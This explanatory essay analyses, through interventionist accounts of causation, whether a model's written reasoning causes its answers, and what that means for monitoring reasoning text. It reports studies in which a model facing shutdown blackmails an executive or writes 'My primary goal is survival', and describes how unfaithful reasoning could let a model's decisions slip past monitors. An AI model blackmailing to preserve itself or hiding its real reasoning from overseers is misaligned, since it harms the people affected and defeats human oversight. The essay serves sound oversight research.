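# When does a model's written reasoning cause its answer?

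## Written reasoning and how it could relate to an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. When a user asks it a question, it can answer at once or write out some reasoning first. Researchers call this reasoning a *chain of thought*, or simply written reasoning. A user can ask for it with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now also train models to produce it. OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, to get models to reason at length before they respond.

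Written reasoning often improves a model's answers, but the gain varies widely by task. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested one model with and without it. With written reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 28% to 43% on algebra word problems but stayed at 96% on easy school science questions.

The text also reads like an explanation, and many people use it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. That use assumes that the written steps helped produce the answer. If they didn't, studying them may reveal little about why the model gave that answer. Interventionism, a philosophical account of causation and explanation, holds roughly that a cause is something whose alteration would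 alter the effect. It suits this problem unusually well because anyone can alter the text.

### From question to answer, one token at a time

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model produces its answer in the same way as the reasoning before it, using the question and everything it has written since.

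With Q for the question, R for the written reasoning and A for the answer, the probability of a whole response splits in two:

P(R, A | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The probability that a model responds to a question with a particular piece of reasoning and then a particular answer is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of the reasoning given the question, and the second is the probability of the answer given the question and the reasoning. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) gives this formula and expands each factor into a product of single-token probabilities.

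Most of the difficulty arises because the second factor includes Q as well as R. As a causal graph, the formula has one path from question to reasoning to answer (Q → R → A) and another directly from question to answer (Q → A). The model's design permits both, but we can't tell from the design how much each path affects the answer to a given problem.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe four possible causal relationships between the instruction (the task description and the wording of the question), the reasoning and the answer. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and only the reasoning directly affects the answer. With a common cause, the instruction produces both, and the reasoning has no effect on the answer. In full connection, the instruction affects the reasoning, and both affect the answer. In isolation,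 neither affects the answer. A model's architecture generally allows full connection, since every token can depend on every earlier one, but on a particular task the model can behave like any of the other three. In their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo fit the causal chain on school maths problems and the common-cause pattern on long addition.

Some reasoning models write a long stretch of thinking, then a shorter worked explanation, then the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) gives the thinking its own node in the graph. This adds arrows to test, but the same doubt applies to each one.

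There is a good argument that, on hard problems, some of the computation behind an answer must pass through the written reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass information up through a stack of layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result computed high in the stack can reach the lower layers only if it is written out as a token and fed back in at the bottom. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. This does not guarantee that the tokens carry the meaning a human reader would take from them, and the argument does not apply to problems short enough to finish inside the network.

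The set-up also lets the experimenter set the supposed cause exactly, which most causal research cannot do. In a drug trial, for example, some patients forget their pills, and those patients may differ from the rest in other ways. Here, if the model, the question and the reasoning text stay the same, the answer's probabilities do too, because the network computes them from those inputs alone. The answer itself can still differ between runs if it is drawn at random from those probabilities. Feeding the same text back into a standard transformer also rebuilds the internal states it had when it wrote the text, because its states at each point depend only on the text up to that point.

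An experimenter can test how different reasoning would have affected the answer by replacing the reasoning text and recording the new probabilities. Lanham and colleagues used this method. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, added the same request for the most likely answer after each, and recorded the probability of every option. Even though the experimenter controls the text exactly, an edit can change more than one feature of it. Changing a single digit may also make the passage look unlike anything the model would have written, and either difference could affect the answer.

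Written reasoning can cause a model's answer even when the reasoning is bad. *CausalFlip* (2026) calls chain of thought "essentially correlational instead of causal" because each step comes from a conditional probability. The objection is that the steps may follow loose associations between words instead of the causal structure of the subject matter. That may well be true, but whether the steps cause the answer is a separate question.

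### Faithfulness and post-hoc reasoning

People usually call the property they want from written reasoning *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They were writing about explanations of language systems in general, including heat-maps that highlight the important words in an input. Lanham and colleagues adopted the definition for chains of thought.

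Jacovi and Goldberg separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation. That may be worse for the defendant than no explanation. Because people can find a wrong explanation convincing, they want tests of faithfulness to exclude human ratings, which measure plausibility. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the process and so misrepresents it somewhere, and no explanation would meet a yes-or-no standard.

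They admit that the definition leaves open what a model's "reasoning process" is and how to compare two such processes. Later authors have answered these questions in competing ways, and some, such as Zaman and Srivastava in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that written reasoning can leave something out without being unfaithful.

A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but as Lanham and colleagues note, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one." By the time the model writes its first word of reasoning, it has already processed the whole question, and its internal states may already settle the answer. Lanham and colleagues call reasoning written after the answer is settled *post-hoc reasoning*.

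There is evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the internal states of five small models at the last token before any reasoning and trained simple classifiers to predict the eventual answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored above 0.98 for every model when the task was to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism. On logical deduction, where written reasoning tended to help most, they scored from 0.69 to 0.88.

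An answer that can be read from a model's internal states may not cause its final answer, so Cox and colleagues also pushed those states towards the opposite answer, and the final answers often flipped. However, they kept pushing at every token while the model wrote, and some of the flipped answers came with newly false premises (in one, the model wrote that Lionel Messi was a basketball player), so part of the influence may have travelled through the text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) find that models from several reasoning families often reach a stable answer partway through their reasoning, well before it ends.

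Post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. If a model works the problem out internally, and that work produces both the text and the answer, the text could describe the work accurately even though the answer didn't depend on the text. Reasoning can also be unfaithful when the answer does depend on it. A text might argue for an answer on one ground while its phrasing carries a hidden signal that supports the answer on another, so a person reading it would get the wrong reason for the answer.

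### Tom's pens

An example helps distinguish the possibilities. A model is asked, "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5. How many pens does he have left?" It writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 5 = 7" and answers 7. Suppose four models all produce this exact transcript.

The *reader* computes its answer from the arithmetic already written in the text. If the text had been "3 × 4 = 14. 14 − 5 = 9", it would have answered 9.

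The *bypasser* computes 7 from the question without using the written text, so replacing the sums with unrelated text would not change its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model built to be somewhat similar, although its training prompts supplied the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it, whereas the bypasser works the answer out. Whether the bypasser's text is faithful depends on how it gets 7. The text is correct if the hidden computation multiplies 3 by 4 and then subtracts 5, but if the model has memorised the answer to a well-known puzzle, the text describes a calculation that never took place.

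The *checker* uses the text as the reader does, unless the text looks wrong, in which case it recomputes the answer from the question. If the text were changed to "3 × 4 = 14", the checker would answer 7, as the bypasser would, even though it took its answer from the text in the original transcript.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) altered single steps in a model's written work on addition problems and found signs that the alteration itself made the model reach its answer by a different route. nostalgebraist's essay describes a human version, in which someone takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and hands control back just as you are about to name the language of Paris. You would probably say French, but that would not mean your own words never guide what you say next.

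The last of the four is the *style-follower*, which responds to the wording or length of the text, not its content. Suppose short lines with equals signs make it calculate carefully from the question, while text in any other style makes it guess hastily, 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. It would then answer 7 even if every number on those lines were wrong, and it might answer 2 if the correct steps were written as a chatty paragraph. The text does cause the answer in a sense, but the content of the steps doesn't affect it. This is the most speculative of the four. Lanham and colleagues mention in a footnote that careful-looking text might prompt a model to imitate a more careful writer, but they cite earlier evidence against this explanation of why written reasoning helps.

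A reader cannot distinguish these models by reading the transcript of a single run, because they differ in what they would have answered if the written reasoning had been different.

### What overseers need from the text

The difference matters most to people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Suppose the answer is a bank transfer instead of a number of pens. If the model is a reader, the monitor sees the plan that will produce the transfer and can object in time. If it is a bypasser, the text can look harmless while the decision comes from somewhere else, and correcting the text would not correct the transfer. If it is a style-follower, the monitor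 could learn nothing from its stated reasons about what would change its behaviour.

A monitor needs more than evidence that the reasoning influences the answer. The bypasser's text might still be an accurate warning. Conversely, in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found some evidence relevant to faithfulness in tests on a model's internals, but a panel of language models had trouble judging that model's analyses of computer code. Even when given the correct answers, the panel labelled only 42% of the analyses correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 53%. Li and colleagues also warn that a developer may release only a summary of the reasoning, and a summary can omit hesitations and reversals that a monitor would want to see.

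Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model has to reason in writing from tasks on which it merely tends to. Written reasoning gives an overseer much assurance only on the first kind, and there may be fewer such tasks in future. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

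## Causes as what an intervention would change

Interventionism starts from the idea that changing a cause changes its effect, and most of the theory is about which changes count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an influential 1993 account by the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price, in which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B.

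A barometer shows the appeal of defining causes by what an intervention would change, and the trouble with it. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms, so a falling needle is a good sign of a storm. If you push the needle down by hand, no storm follows, which suggests that the needle doesn't cause storms. But if you check the air pressure first and push the needle down only on low-pressure days, storms will still follow, even though you are acting freely.

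Placebos raise a different problem. Suppose patients recover because taking a pill encourages them, while the drug in the pill does nothing. If the experimenter freely decides who takes the drug, those who take it will still recover more often.

### Woodward's conditions

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward left free agents out of it and asked what causal features a manipulation must have. Call the supposed cause X, the effect Y and the manipulation I. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions that I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

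1. I is the only cause of X. Your hand has to override the air pressure completely. For written reasoning, the experimenter's text has to replace whatever the model would have written.
2. I does not affect Y by a route that avoids X. The placebo case breaks this condition. So would an experimenter who pasted in new reasoning and also added "check your work" to the question.
3. I has no cause that affects Y by a route that avoids X. Checking the air pressure before moving the needle breaks this one. A researcher would break it by putting false sums only into hard questions and then comparing the results with easy questions left alone.
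4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except for those that lie on the path from X to Y. The question and the model itself have to stay the same.

If X is the whole reasoning text, pasting in a replacement meets these conditions about as well as any experiment could. The conditions are harder to meet when X is narrower, such as the content of one step.

### Setting a value and observing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a compact notation for the same idea. In his models, an equation gives each variable's value in terms of its direct causes. To intervene on X, you delete the equation for X, write X = x in its place and leave every other equation alone. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after that change, and it can differ from P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y when you merely observe that X = x. For the barometer:

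P(storm | needle low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(needle low)) = P(storm)

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the operator to a whole chain of thought R while holding the question fixed, which gives P(A | do(R = r), Q = q). For an ordinary language model, this equals P(A | R = r, Q = q), because the network processes the text the same way whoever wrote it. Once the question is fixed, no common cause like the air pressure remains. If you pool many questions, the question can again be a common cause. Transcripts that contain "12 − 5 = 7" mostly end in the answer 7, but the question may have produced both the equation and the answer.

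*Project Ariadne* (2026) intervenes on a single step instead. It replaces the step with one that contradicts it and has the model regenerate all the later steps, so the result includes any effect the edit has through them. A different experiment would keep the old later steps to test whether the answer draws directly on the edited step. In the problem about Tom's pens, this would mean changing the first sum to "3 × 4 = 14" and keeping "12 − 5 = 7" after it.

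In either experiment, the size of an effect is a difference between two settings. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as the value Y would take under do(X = x) minus the value it would take under do(X = x′), with B the same in both. When chance is involved, the difference is between expected values. For written reasoning, one version is:

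P(A = 7 | do(R = r), Q = q) − P(A = 7 | do(R = r′), Q = q)

The effect of r is always relative to some other text and a particular question.

### Total and contributing causes

A cause can also work in two ways that cancel out. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) discusses a standard example. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancies, which can cause thrombosis too. If the two influences are equally strong, giving women the pill will not change how many of them develop thrombosis.

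Suppose each unit of X changes Y directly by a and changes Z by b, while each unit of Z changes Y by c. The total effect of X on Y is a + bc, which is zero when a = −bc. Woodward would say that X is then not a *total* cause of Y but is still a *contributing* cause, because if you hold Z fixed with a separate intervention and then change X, Y changes. In the case of the pill, you would hold pregnancy fixed.

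Similarly, an error in a reasoning step might pull the model towards a wrong answer and also prompt it to recheck its work. If the two influences cancel out, the error doesn't change the model's accuracy, even though the answer depends on the step in two ways. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't show that the text had no influence. Neither notion is enough to establish what produced the answer on a particular occasion, which is a question about actual causation.

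### The charge of circularity

Critics have long complained that this account is circular. An intervention on X has to cause a change in X and must not cause a change in Y by another route, so the definition of causation already contains the word "cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia agrees and says the critics have, if anything, understated the problem. Interventionism can't reduce causation to something non-causal.

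The reply is that the conditions don't include whether X causes Y, which is what we want to find out. To use them, an experimenter has to know how the pasted text got there and what else changed along with it, but she doesn't have to know beforehand whether the text affects the answer. It must be possible to describe an experiment without assuming the effect it tests for, or nobody could learn about causes by doing one.

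The account isn't empty either, because it conflicts with other theories of causation. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. Interventionists count the failure as a cause, since watering would have saved the plant. Under theories that require a physical process from cause to effect, the failure is not a cause.

Papineau thinks talk of interventions is only a technical way of saying that a cause's influence is its correlation with the effect once you allow for the effect's other causes, and he wants a deeper theory of what makes that so. He may well be right about the metaphysics, but he grants that correlations under interventions measure causal influence, which is all we need to judge an experiment on a language model.

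### Why "some edit would change the answer" is too weak

The fact that some edit to a model's written reasoning would change its answer is not enough to show that the original reasoning caused the original answer. Such an edit almost always exists. For example, if we replace a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question with "The answer is B", many models that would have chosen C will now choose B, including some that would have chosen C without writing anything.

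Models don't always follow text like this. Kang and colleagues altered the final sum in GPT-OSS-20B's written addition at a point where the model only had to copy it, and the model copied the altered sum only about half the time. But the weak claim is true if just one edit changes the answer, and if any shift in the answer's probability counts as a change, nearly every edit will do so. The claim would then be true of the reader, and also of most real models that behave like the bypasser on ordinary arithmetic.

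A useful causal claim has to name the variable, the contrast and the range of edits. For Tom's pens, one such claim could be that if we keep the question and layout unchanged, replace 12 with any whole number from 6 to 20, and redo the subtraction to match, the answer changes to that number minus 5. This claim is true of the reader and false of the bypasser, the checker and the style-follower.

A poor choice of variable can spoil an experiment by making its intervention ambiguous. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial that uses diet to set patients' total cholesterol. Total cholesterol has two main components, one that protects against heart disease and one that promotes it, and many mixtures of the two add up to the same total. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore ambiguous, even in a trial with no confounding or random error.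 "Corrupt a step" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean changing a digit, swapping in an unrelated sentence or writing gibberish, and there is no reason to expect the same result from each.

Philosophers disagree about how far interventionism can guide the choice of variables. Woodward accepts that researchers who use different variables will often reach different causal conclusions, and he proposes criteria for choosing well. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the theory puts too few effective constraints on variables to explain why a fairly abstract explanation is sometimes the best one. Her objection also applies to written reasoning. If the variable is the exact string of tokens, almost any text has some effect, but we learn nothing about which features matter. A variable that records only whether the text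 favours B leaves out the steps of the reasoning.

Michael Strevens concludes that interventionism makes causation relative to one's perspective, but *Interventionism Defended* rejects this conclusion. For tests of reasoning, the relativity seems harmless as long as researchers state the variable and the contrast they chose, because whether the answer changes is then a fact about the model.

Published definitions differ in how fully they specify the intervention. *LIFT* (2025) calls reasoning faithful if the answer "causally depends" on the steps, but this definition does not specify what the steps should be compared with. Its measure replaces a step with a counterfactual statement, using a collection of arithmetic equations and facts from Wikidata, and records how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. A different replacement could give a different score. *RFEval* (2026) defines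 causal influence relative to a particular piece of counter-reasoning. However, it counts a change in the position taken by either the later reasoning or the answer, so reasoning can pass even if the answer stays the same. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) is stricter. Each of its interventions has a target answer known in advance, and only a change to that answer counts as a success, whereas other tests count any drop in performance.

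A causal claim also needs to name the outcome. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited what models acting as agents had written about the state of a log file. When the file was locked, the edit made one model, Qwen3-8B, about 67 times as likely to produce a command to move it (an increase of 4.2 in log-probability). Yet no edited run on a locked file ended with the model moving it. A few complete commands did change in other ways, so whether the edit had an effect depends on which outcome the researchers count.

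### Two meanings of "invariant"

Woodward's term "invariance" can cause confusion here. He calls a *relation* invariant if it keeps holding when someone intervenes on the cause. The link between needle and storm isn't invariant, because it breaks when you move the needle by hand. The reader's rule, "take the stated product and subtract 5", is invariant over the range of numbers for which it keeps working.

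People who test language models may instead call an *answer* invariant when it stays the same after an edit, which is nearly the opposite of Woodward's sense. When the reader's rule is invariant in Woodward's sense, its answer has to change whenever the stated product changes. The bypasser's answer stays at 7 regardless of the text, so its text and answer stop matching when an intervention changes the stated product. Calling an answer "unchanged" when it stays the same after an edit avoids the ambiguity.

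### What else an edit changes

An edit that changes the content of a reasoning step can also make the reasoning longer, less fluent or less plausible. If one of these side effects influences the answer, the edit breaks the condition that an intervention on the step's content must affect the answer only through that content.

Researchers who study how texts affect human readers have the same problem. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which usually comes with positive emotion. The *natural* effect of optimism on readers includes the effect of that emotion, while the *isolated* effect excludes it. *Text-Transport* aims to estimate the natural effect, partly because optimism without positive emotion is hard to interpret.

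*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) aims to estimate the isolated effect, which it defines as the average effect of the chosen attribute over all possible variations of the rest of the text. Researchers have to approximate "the rest of the text", and a poor approximation can bias the estimate. Tests of reasoning can legitimately target either the natural or the isolated effect, depending on the question. A monitor needs the natural effect to learn what usually follows when a model expresses doubt, but something closer to the isolated effect to learn whether the doubt itself matters.

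A control edit can remove some of the uncertainty. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner require that changes after an intervention on a network's internal states not be explainable as mere disturbance, and the same standard makes sense for text. *Computation, Not Memory* paired each real edit with a harmless one that changed only letter case. The researchers also used the model's internal states to score how it represented the file's state. In Qwen3-8B, the score was 8.8 with no edit, 8.3 after the harmless edit and 2.5 after the real one. This is good evidence that tampering with the text had little effect by itself, but a false statement might still disturb the model in a way that a change of letter case cannot.

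### On-policy and off-policy edits

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) instead have the model write the edit. They call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. Sentences that are handwritten or taken from a different context are usually off-policy.

The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy edits in fictional scenarios where a model could expose someone's private information. In one, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to wipe it is having an affair. Models sometimes respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as ones expressing doubt or ethical concern, or suggesting an alternative. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or the same model's other runs.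 For the on-policy ones, they sampled a batch of possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

The effects of the off-policy insertions clustered near zero, while the on-policy insertions had much larger effects, cutting the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100% for some targets. Insertions at randomly chosen positions showed a similar pattern. If this holds widely, many experiments with handwritten edits have underestimated how much a model's decisions depend on its reasoning.

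The immediate effects were less one-sided. Macar and colleagues also checked whether each inserted sentence changed the plan in the text right after it. In the blackmail scenario, 67.4% of on-policy sentences did, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% of off-policy ones. On maths problems the results were mixed. Only 9.2% of handwritten sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 32.3% of on-policy sentences, but the on-policy sentences had a slightly higher average effect-size score. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths may depend less on context.

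The handwritten and model-written sentences also differ in content. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One of the model's own sentences, "However, that's speculative", came right after a far-fetched idea about who might have the executive's passcode, and it is a better objection. Some of the advantage of on-policy edits may come from this difference in content rather than from their being the kind of thing the model would write.

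### What resampling costs

Resampling means choosing among continuations, which could reintroduce other causes of the answer, depending on what the filter checks. In the insertion experiment, the filter checked only the new sentence. With the earlier text fixed, the model samples that sentence at random, and the answer's probabilities then depend only on the text, so no hidden factor confounds the result. However, the experiment measures a natural effect, because the filter also lets through everything that tends to accompany doubt in the model's own writing.

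Resampling also covers a limited range of changes. A model that nearly always multiplies 3 by 4 correctly will almost never write "3 × 4 = 14", so resampling can hardly test how it would continue after that error.

A filter that looks at *later* text is more worrying. Macar and colleagues noticed that models often repeat an idea after someone has deleted it. They therefore developed a second measure, which keeps only the runs in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence S ever comes back:

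importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A | nothing like S appears from that point on) ‖ p(A | S is present) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical.

Papineau illustrates the danger of selecting cases this way with an example. Anxiety and weight both raise blood pressure, and in the general population they are unrelated. Among people who all have the same blood pressure, they become negatively correlated, because someone with little anxiety must have reached that pressure some other way. Fixing a common effect creates a correlation between its causes. Here, whether an idea comes back depends on both the deletion and everything else the model happens to write afterwards. By keeping only the runs where the idea doesn't come back, the researchers also select runs that went in a different direction for other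 reasons.

This matters most for sentences that set out a plan. If the model never again mentions a plan to blackmail during a run, it very likely doesn't blackmail anyone in that run, even if the deleted sentence had no effect. The high scores that Macar and colleagues report for planning sentences are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Their finding about self-preservation is harder to explain this way. Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, so the researchers had little selecting to do, and the divergence was only about 0.001 to 0.003.

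### When the edit changes the mechanism

Pearl's definition requires an intervention to leave other mechanisms undisturbed, including the one that leads from X to Y. Papineau points out that even randomised trials can fail this requirement. Patients who know they have been assigned a drug at random may become anxious, and the anxiety may disrupt a mechanism that works normally in everyone else.

Kang and colleagues found signs of something similar in their addition experiments. When they changed a digit in one written step, GPT-OSS-20B's next result followed the change 21.1% of the time. They then repeated the test while forcing the model to use attention patterns, which control how much each token draws on each earlier one, copied from unedited runs. The next result now followed the change 73.3% of the time. When they copied the patterns from other edited runs instead, the figure was 14.7%,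 so copying patterns doesn't by itself make the model follow the altered digit. Most likely, the error leads the model to draw less on the altered step than it normally would.

The edit is still an intervention if X is the whole text, because the network is the same function as before and the shift in attention is part of how it responds to new text. If X is only the number in that step, the edit also introduces a mistake, which has an influence of its own. The low figure of 21.1% correctly measures what the model does with a wrong number, but it is a poor guide to how much the model relies on a right one.

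The ideal experiment would change the number without making it look wrong, but no text may be able to do this. Woodward faced a similar difficulty with the moon and the tides, since any physical process that moved the moon might disturb the tides in some other way. He answered that we can still use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if the moon alone were moved. We have no comparable theory of language models. Freezing the attention patterns is an attempt to find out by experiment, but it also puts the network into a combination of states it would not normally reach.

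Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, give some reason to doubt that all this happens because models notice that someone has tampered with their reasoning. They edited the reasoning of four recent open models, warned them that this might have happened and asked whether it had. The models generally did only modestly better than chance. Even when the second half of the reasoning was missing, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

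When Napa and colleagues told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models could point to it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one question set. They could point to a paraphrased or deleted step only a low single-digit percentage of the time.

These results don't contradict those of Kang and colleagues, because a network can give less weight to a false sum without being able to report that anyone changed it. But they mean that a model's failure to mention an edit is no evidence that the edit was clean.

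## Truncation tests and dependence on the reasoning

The simplest way to change a model's written reasoning is to delete some of it. Lanham and colleagues introduced a test called *early answering*, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer from what remains. If the answer rarely changes, they infer that much of the reasoning was post hoc.

### Early answering

They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). Its training had included human feedback, to make it a helpful assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, and its 100 chains of thought per question averaged four sentences. The test has four steps:

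1. Record the answer the model gives after the complete chain.
2. Delete everything after sentence k, starting with k = 0 (no reasoning at all) and adding back one sentence at a time.
3. After each cut, ask the model for the single most likely answer.
4. Check whether it matches the recorded answer.

Let m(f) be the share of answers that match when a fraction f of the reasoning remains. The area over the curve (AOC) is then:

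AOC = 1 − ∫₀¹ m(f) df

Lanham and colleagues calculated the AOC separately for chains of each length, then averaged the results, weighting each length by how common it was. An AOC of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. An AOC of 0.44 means roughly that the answer changed 44% of the time, averaged over all the places to cut. The researchers treat a higher AOC as a sign of less post-hoc reasoning.

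| Question set | AOC | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
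| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point. Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy if it makes about as many right answers wrong as it corrects. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful even where it doesn't help. Alternatively, the model may have had no strong preference among the options, so almost any change to the text could change its answer. It would help to know how often two complete chains for the same LogiQA question led to different answers.

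Cutting the text removes steps, but it also makes the text shorter and usually removes the sentence that states the answer, because this model almost always gave its conclusion near the end. On AQuA, the model seldom gave its original answer until the shortened chain reached the last two steps. The model may have needed those steps to finish the calculation, or it may just have copied the answer from them.

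### Filler tokens

Deleting text also reduces the computation available for the answer. The network does a round of processing for every token, so a longer text gives it more computation even if the words are useless. Lanham and colleagues tested whether this extra computation explains the benefit of written reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets of questions, and it fell slightly on some. They concluded that extra computation alone wasn't responsible for the benefit.

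Several newer models do gain from filler. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues had warned against extending the null results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 to larger models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models fairly easy competition maths problems and made them answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. On a set of generated arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from a shorter sequence of numbers. Even for Opus 4.5, filler provides only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning, since the model solved about 91% of the competition problems with 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

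Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a much larger gain on small systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. They then used *activation patching*, copying a model's internal numerical states from one run into another to see what changes. They paired questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" with others that had the same number to add but a different fact to recall. When they copied only the states at the dots from the other question's run, that question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. The dots were identical in both runs, so the copied states must have carried information about the question.

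Filler can also help without any such hidden work. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and found that the benefit depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. In one multiplication experiment, accuracy still improved when the researchers stopped the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, so the model can't have used those positions to work on the problem. The filler may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

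Early answering could therefore change a bypasser's answer even if the model never used the content of the steps. The model might work the problem out internally but need the extra computation that the additional tokens allow, and cutting the text would remove some of it. Replacing the deleted sentences with filler would partly control for this.

### From an unchanged answer to post-hoc reasoning

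Lanham and colleagues argue that if further steps no longer change the model's answer, the model probably wrote them "after the conclusion was already inevitable". Spelled out, the argument starts from an observation and needs three further premises:

1. Cut off after sentence k, the model gives the same answer as it does after the complete reasoning.
2. A model that gives an answer when cut off has already settled on it.
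3. If the later sentences leave the model's top answer the same, they have no effect on the answer.
4. If the later sentences have no effect, they could not have changed the answer.

If the three premises hold, everything after sentence k was post hoc. Each premise can fail, though, and Lanham and colleagues don't present the test as conclusive.

**A model may not have settled on an answer before it is forced to give one.** If its reasoning is cut short, it may guess correctly. Asking for the answer is also an intervention, and may lead the model to form an answer it didn't yet have. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Theater* that the network makes a few more passes before a forced answer appears, and can use them to combine information from the text so far.

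In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers forced a model to answer forecasting questions without reasoning. On 67% of them, it gave the answer it most often reached when allowed to reason. For two-thirds of the questions, reasoning also concentrated the model's probability on its leading candidate answer. The model therefore seems more likely to have started with a preferred answer than with a final decision.

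**A model's top answer can stay the same while its probability changes.** Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 40% after two sentences of reasoning and 95% after all five, and C is the most likely answer throughout. The last three sentences raised the probability of C by 55 percentage points, a large effect on any interventionist measure, but early answering detects no change because the top answer is the same. If the model samples its answer from these probabilities, it will choose C more than twice as often after five sentences as after two.

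*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports a graded version of the test that would detect this. The researchers cut each chain of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and compared the probability of the model's original answer at each cut with its probability after the full chain. In nearly all the models they trained, the probability rose as more of the chain remained. They conclude that the models use their reasoning. The result is good evidence that the text influences the answer, though some of the rise may come from the text stating the answer.

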